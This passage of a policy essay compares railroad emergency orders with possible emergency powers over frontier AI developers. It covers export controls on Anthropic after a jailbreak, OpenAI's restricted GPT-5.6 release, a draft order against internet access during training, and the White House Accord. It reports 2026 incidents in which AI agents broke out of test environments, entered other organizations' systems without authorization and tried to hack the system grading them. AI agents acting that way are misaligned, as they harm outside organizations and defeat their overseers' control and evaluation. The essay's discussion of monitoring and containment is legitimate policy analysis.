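| Expiry | Lapses 30 days after the order if a petition is undecided, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the emergency continues | No comparable limit |
| Court review | Ordinary standards | Ordinary standards excluded |

The missing time limit made no difference to Anthropic, because Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. The vague finding did more harm, because a company that doesn't know exactly what the government is worried about can't easily address the concern, and outside engineers can't check whether it is sound.

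Anthropic could apply for a license as a possible route to relief, but the House members had to ask what criteria Commerce would use, how long it would take, and who in the administration would decide. Judge Gesell struck down FRA's order to the Louisville & Nashville for similar vagueness. His ruling rested partly on constitutional requirements, and Congress can't exempt the Commerce Department from those. Judges do tend to defer more to the government, though, when a case involves national security.

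### The executive order and GPT-5.6

The letter imposed nothing on Anthropic's competitors. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Ten days later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

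OpenAI agreed. It released GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

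Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, whereas Anthropic's withdrawal was forced. OpenAI's customers still had to wait about 12 days for the new model, but they lost less than Anthropic's customers because they had not yet built anything on it.

Both episodes followed Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Trump said he did not intend to create a mandatory license, and Just Security argued that he could not have lawfully created one because the order invoked no statute that would allow it. He assigned the work on frontier models mainly to the Treasury, with the defense and homeland security departments. NIST,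 the Commerce Department's standards agency, was among those to be consulted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Early access would not necessarily have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, the government had helped test the model's safeguards for weeks before the launch, and the jailbreak became known afterward. Testing before release can catch some problems, but someone still has to decide what to do about those found later.

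### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House said it finished the framework on August 1 but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare (Conner, 2026), called the result a "de facto" licensing system and listed what the secrecy leaves open: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that can't see the framework may not know whether its next model falls under it. TSA also withheld its second pipeline directive from the public, but it gave the text to the companies that had to comply.

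Conner had made the case for the label in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step created a license, but argued that after Commerce forced one company's models offline, every other developer would treat a government request as a threat, as he thought OpenAI had. He accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. But he wanted Congress to make that power subject to disclosure and court review, because officials acting in secret could favor a friendly company or give one political party early access before an election.

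The administration rejects much of this. Kessler told the House committee that the letter to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said a Commerce center for AI standards does such assessments. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but doubted that more regulation meant more security. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if a company did not follow the path in the executive order.

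That last remark, from the official who runs the export controls, is the best evidence for Conner's view. "Licensing" overstates the law, since no law forbids a developer to release a model without approval, and a developer that refused a request might well win in court, given how doubtful the export theory is. But the term describes the incentives fairly well, because the developer would have to be willing to lose its newest product for weeks while it waited for a ruling.

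The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

### One company among several with similar models

Whether binding only Anthropic made sense depends mostly on whether Fable 5 could do something dangerous that its rivals could not. If it could, a single-firm order was the right kind, and an industry-wide order would have removed safe products with no safety benefit. If GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, the order protected almost nobody. A shipper on a closed railroad may have no other line to use, but software companies and criminals can often switch to another AI model in an afternoon.

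The House members asked Commerce this, and whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard. Without those results, nobody outside the government can say which case it was. Within a few days of June 12, Commerce could have tried the jailbreak on the other leading models or asked their developers to, just as FRA quickly checked the other container-car designs in 1972. If it did, it has not publicly relied on the results.

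A common test would also have addressed the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how the military used its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls in June. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and Rasser was careful not to base his criticism on that claim. But when an agency singles out one of several similar companies without disclosing its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether its motive was good. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as a sign that the policy reached beyond Anthropic. The request does make pure retaliation less likely, although asking OpenAI to delay a launch was much milder than making Anthropic withdraw a product.

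No public evidence shows whether the withdrawal prevented an attack. Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that had led to harm, but the model had been public for only a few days. The government may have had classified reasons to expect worse.

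## An industry-wide emergency order for AI developers

Without first holding a hearing, no American agency can order all frontier developers to change how they train and test their models. Existing laws give officials some power over exports, disclosure and, in Europe, the sale of models, but they mostly don't cover a danger inside a company's own test machines.

### Who could act today

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 bound only Anthropic. The department could bind every developer by publishing an export rule, which Congress has exempted from notice and comment. It issued such a rule in January 2025, requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Export controls restrict what reaches foreigners, so they would be a poor basis for ordering a company in San Francisco to disconnect its own computers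 from the internet.

Other federal emergency powers are no better suited to such an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency directives on computer security, but only to federal agencies. The Defense Production Act, which the government used to restart Sable's pipelines, exists mainly to make companies supply things, so using it to halt a company's work would be awkward.

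California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but has a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both laws cover all large developers, but neither lets an official order a developer to stop.

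The European Union's AI Act comes closer to an emergency order power. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases the Commission can act at once and hear the provider afterward, as FRA does.

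But the Commission has to deal with one provider at a time, and the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore withdraw a released model from the European market, but it would struggle to regulate how a company tests the next one. Companies' compliance documents also focus on released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the California and European laws, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to models the company uses internally.

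### Proposals for a stronger power

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to license the most powerful AI systems. In an emergency, the agency could have halted work at one developer or across the industry. The bill was the closest of these proposals to FRA's power, although FRA's power does not come with a full licensing system.

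The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they had taken part in a federal testing program. It would apply to all developers above a threshold, but as a permanent condition of release, not an emergency measure. By September 2026, lawmakers were also calling for AI "kill switches", as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Requiring developers to build a kill switch would help in an emergency, but someone would still need the authority to order a company to use it.

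Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that the government be able to stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wanted a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supported the power but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. A state could then presumably add an emergency power of its own.

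| Power or proposal | One developer or all | Reaches training and testing inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | One | Only foreigners' access |
| Export-control rule | All | Only foreigners' access |
| California and New York laws | All above a threshold | Disclosure and reports only |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | One at a time | Mostly not |
| Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | Either | Yes |
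| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | All above a threshold | No, release only |
| Amodei's proposal (2026) | One model at a time | Yes |

### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a group of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work.

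Other developers have had incidents too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. In September, another OpenAI agent got online from a training environment. Stan reported that it ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

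These incidents are good evidence that the problem extends beyond one company. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the July incident had happened to it. The incidents are weaker evidence about severity, because the July incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. FRA's power does not cover harm limited to computer systems, so an AI version would need to include such harm.

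The case for an emergency therefore depends on what more capable agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such harm could easily occur before a formal proceeding ended, but an imminent hazard must also be substantially likely, and one executive's view that something "could" happen does not establish that likelihood. An agency would want its own tests of what the current models can do.

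### A draft order

Suppose Congress had given an agency a power like FRA's, with damage to computer systems added, and the agency had acted in the fall of 2026. An order on the pattern of Emergency Order No. 28 might read as follows:

1. The agency finds that training or testing AI agents on machines with a route to the live internet is an unsafe practice, because agents at several developers have entered other organizations' systems this way.
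2. The order covers every training run and pre-release test in which a model can run code or use software tools, at every developer above a set size.
3. No covered run may have live internet access until the developer has a written plan in force.
4. The plan lists each environment that needs access, explains why a stored copy of the web would not do, and specifies which sites the model can reach. It also describes how the developer will detect a breach and how quickly it will stop the model.
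5. The plan takes effect when the agency approves it, or after 14 days if the agency has not replied.
6. Within ten days, every covered developer tells the agency about any case in the past year in which a model reached a system it was not supposed to reach.
7. The agency may grant special approval for another method that is at least as safe, and publishes the approval without the security details.
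8. A developer may petition for review and demand a formal hearing. The order lapses 30 days after the petition unless the agency has decided it or found in writing that the hazard continues.
9. The order expires after six months. The agency may renew it once, for another six months, if it has published a proposed rule by then.

A developer training an agent to write software could often comply without a plan. The agent may need common software packages, but the developer can copy them onto an isolated server first. A developer testing an agent that books travel has a better reason for live access, because a stored copy of an airline's website cannot accept a booking. The developer's plan might let the agent reach 12 named sites through a single monitored gateway, and require shutting the agent down if it tried to connect to anything else.

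An AI agency would have perhaps a dozen plans to read, compared with FRA's hundreds of parking plans, so it could approve each one in advance, as TSA did. The 14-day limit keeps a slow agency from stopping legitimate research indefinitely, but it could also let a bad plan take effect unread, which was Riverkeeper's objection to FRA's system.

Emergency Order No. 28 let a railroad keep someone with a train until it had a plan. The draft does not include a similar option, because a person watching an agent may not notice a breach in time or be able to stop it, and the agent can do a great deal while the person works out what it is doing.

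The limit of one year in total is meant to keep the order from lasting like TSA's cybersecurity directives, which have been in place for more than five years. The limit would be hard to meet. FRA took 13 months just to propose its rule on parked trains, and if the AI agency were equally slow, the order would expire with nothing to replace it. A longer limit would reduce that risk, but AI training methods change quickly, and a two-year-old order might well regulate a practice that companies had abandoned.

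### Whether the order would have worked

A ban on internet access would have removed the easiest route out of a test environment. But a company can intend to isolate a machine and fail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its controls after July. An agent still got online in September, when the company was moving some of its work to the new controls.

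The plan's requirements for detecting and stopping a breach therefore matter at least as much as the ban. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected worrying activity. Staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. So an agent could keep running for about an hour even if everyone followed the procedure.

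OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool, built since then, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to act. An order should limit the total time from the first unauthorized connection to the stop.

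### What OpenAI already does

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, goes further than the draft in some respects. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and work stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has gone online. The draft would let a developer keep an internet connection it could justify.

OpenAI also wants more documentation than the draft requires. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make such a case for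 AI as rigorously as engineers do for aircraft or nuclear plants. A containment plan is easier to write because it only has to establish what a model can connect to and how the developer will stop it.

For OpenAI, the order would mostly add outside approval, a duty to report incidents and a penalty for breaking its promises. It would change much more at a developer that had done less.

### Which developers and models to cover

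A threshold of 10^26 training operations, the number in California's law, would be a poor way to choose which models to cover. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the count includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stage of training, and many of the models used "considerably less" than the threshold. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, according to a reply there.

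If the order covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer could leave an agent trained with 8 × 10^25 operations connected to the internet without any plan. That agent might be better at breaking into computers than an older model that the order covered. The order would also miss increasingly capable models as training became more efficient. If companies learned to do the same training with a third of the computing power, a model that had needed 2.4 × 10^26 operations would need only 8 × 10^25, and the order would no longer cover it.

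Lowering the threshold would help for a while. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and that threshold would easily cover the example. But any fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve, and a very low one would also cover universities and small companies.

Applying the threshold to the company is a better solution. California's law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. An order could use that definition and cover all of the company's agents, including those that run on smaller models. It could still miss a new company that reached the frontier with fewer operations, so the agency might add a second test based on annual spending on computing, which an auditor can check from the accounts.

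OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main problem for a containment order is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which trains models to write code, among other things, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they attack a computer system.

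### Binding rivals together

Containment is expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, and estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion a year running models in training and tests would spend another $200 million monitoring them. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could spend that $200 million on improving its models. An order would remove that advantage among the companies it covered.

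In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although Siddiqui noted that agreement could be difficult (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Amodei added that some kinds of coordination are legally challenging without government support, presumably in part because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The companies wouldn't need an agreement to pause if the government ordered each of them to do so.

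One company may achieve little by slowing down alone. In November, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thought this was a slight underestimate. Competition is not the only reason the estimate is so low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research, so the delay would have set it back by less than six weeks even if it had no competitors.

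The length of the delay also depends heavily on the type of restriction. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland projected that if companies kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explained that a 60-day wait would gain only about four months because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

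These forecasts are uncertain, and they concern the speed of AI progress, whereas the draft order is meant only to contain AI agents. If Anthropic keeps its agents off the internet, they can't attack anyone, whatever OpenAI does. A containment order would therefore be useful even if it bound only some of the world's developers, but an order to slow down might achieve little unless it covered nearly all of them.

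### Where the railroad model fits badly

FRA wrote orders for hundreds of railroads, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. An agency could send each of them its own order within a day. Courts might treat an order to five companies as five individual decisions, which would strengthen each company's claim to a prompt hearing on its own facts. A single order would still spare the agency from proving a separate fault at each company, and it would automatically cover a developer that crossed the threshold later. With so few companies, though, the agency would have little excuse for not studying each one's methods.

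The lack of an inspection record is a more serious problem. FRA could at least cite its own inspectors' findings in Emergency Order No. 28, but an AI agency would know only about incidents that companies had noticed and chosen to disclose. A developer with poor monitoring might report nothing and look safer than one that searched its records carefully. The ten-day report in the draft order would collect more cases, but it would still depend on developers' own records.

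Outside evaluators could fill some of this gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with roughly the same access as its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei has compared this to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. If other developers did the same, an agency could learn how many test environments the evaluators had examined and how many of those had an unauthorized route to the internet, giving it the kind of rate that FRA never had.

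But the evaluators would have to be free to share what they found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the information from helping other developers, which is a reasonable aim in a public document. An agency would need the full version, and probably also a law that protects the evidence from disclosure. The dispute over oil-train notices arose after an agency promised confidentiality that its order did not provide.

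Developers also use different methods to isolate their systems, whereas every railroad already knew how to set a hand brake. One company may isolate a whole data center, while another runs each agent in its own sealed environment. Like TSA's later pipeline directives, the draft requires a result and lets each developer choose how to achieve it. The required result is that no unapproved connection occurs, and leaving the method open avoids imposing one flawed technique on every developer. OpenAI has adopted a useful standard for judging such designs: a single compromised program or service should not be enough to give a model unauthorized internet access.

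The order would not cover foreign developers. Canada and the United States each issued an order after Lac-Mégantic, but nobody could count on China to match an American order on AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, by leaving them weaker models to learn from and less advanced work to steal. That is a plausible reply to objections about a slowdown, but it does little to answer objections about containment, since a Chinese developer could still connect its agents to the internet. The better reply is that containing American agents removes one source of attacks without making Chinese agents more dangerous.

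The order would be harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It could cover an American company while it trained and tested such a model. Once the company had published the weights, thousands of people could give the model internet access, and most would fall below any sensible threshold. An agency could require more testing before publication, but that would restrict release and need its own finding of danger, so the agency should not include it in an order about test environments.

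### The White House Accord

The government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of protection at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

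- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, so the accord addresses the same danger as the draft order. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

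The accord had no deadlines until December 3, 65 days after the signing, when the administration's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. The standards for internal controls and the board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The agreement did not settle which "critical areas" the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), which relayed Semafor's reporting. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

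| | Draft emergency order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every developer above the threshold | Six companies that signed |
| Main demand | No live internet access without an approved plan | Internal controls and outside audits |
| First deadline | Immediate; incident reports within 10 days | 93 days after signing |
| Who receives the findings | The agency | A committee of each company's board |
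| Penalty | Fines, as under FRA's orders | None |
| Scope | One dangerous practice | Monitoring and alignment generally |

The accord is broader than any single emergency order should be, and it calls for companies to set up the staff and audits they would need to comply with one. It did not require an act of Congress. Its auditors could eventually produce something like FRA's inspection record, but they report to the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers provides for sending their findings to the government. Sending them would be a cheap improvement, because the companies have already agreed to pay for the audits.

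Amazon and Microsoft also train large models but are not among the six signatories. A company that stays out of the accord, or signs and then hires a lenient auditor, can save money at the expense of the others. An AI agency could make OpenAI's rule against internet access during training binding on all these companies, as FRA did with the railroads' voluntary speed limit, but only if Congress first gave it the power.
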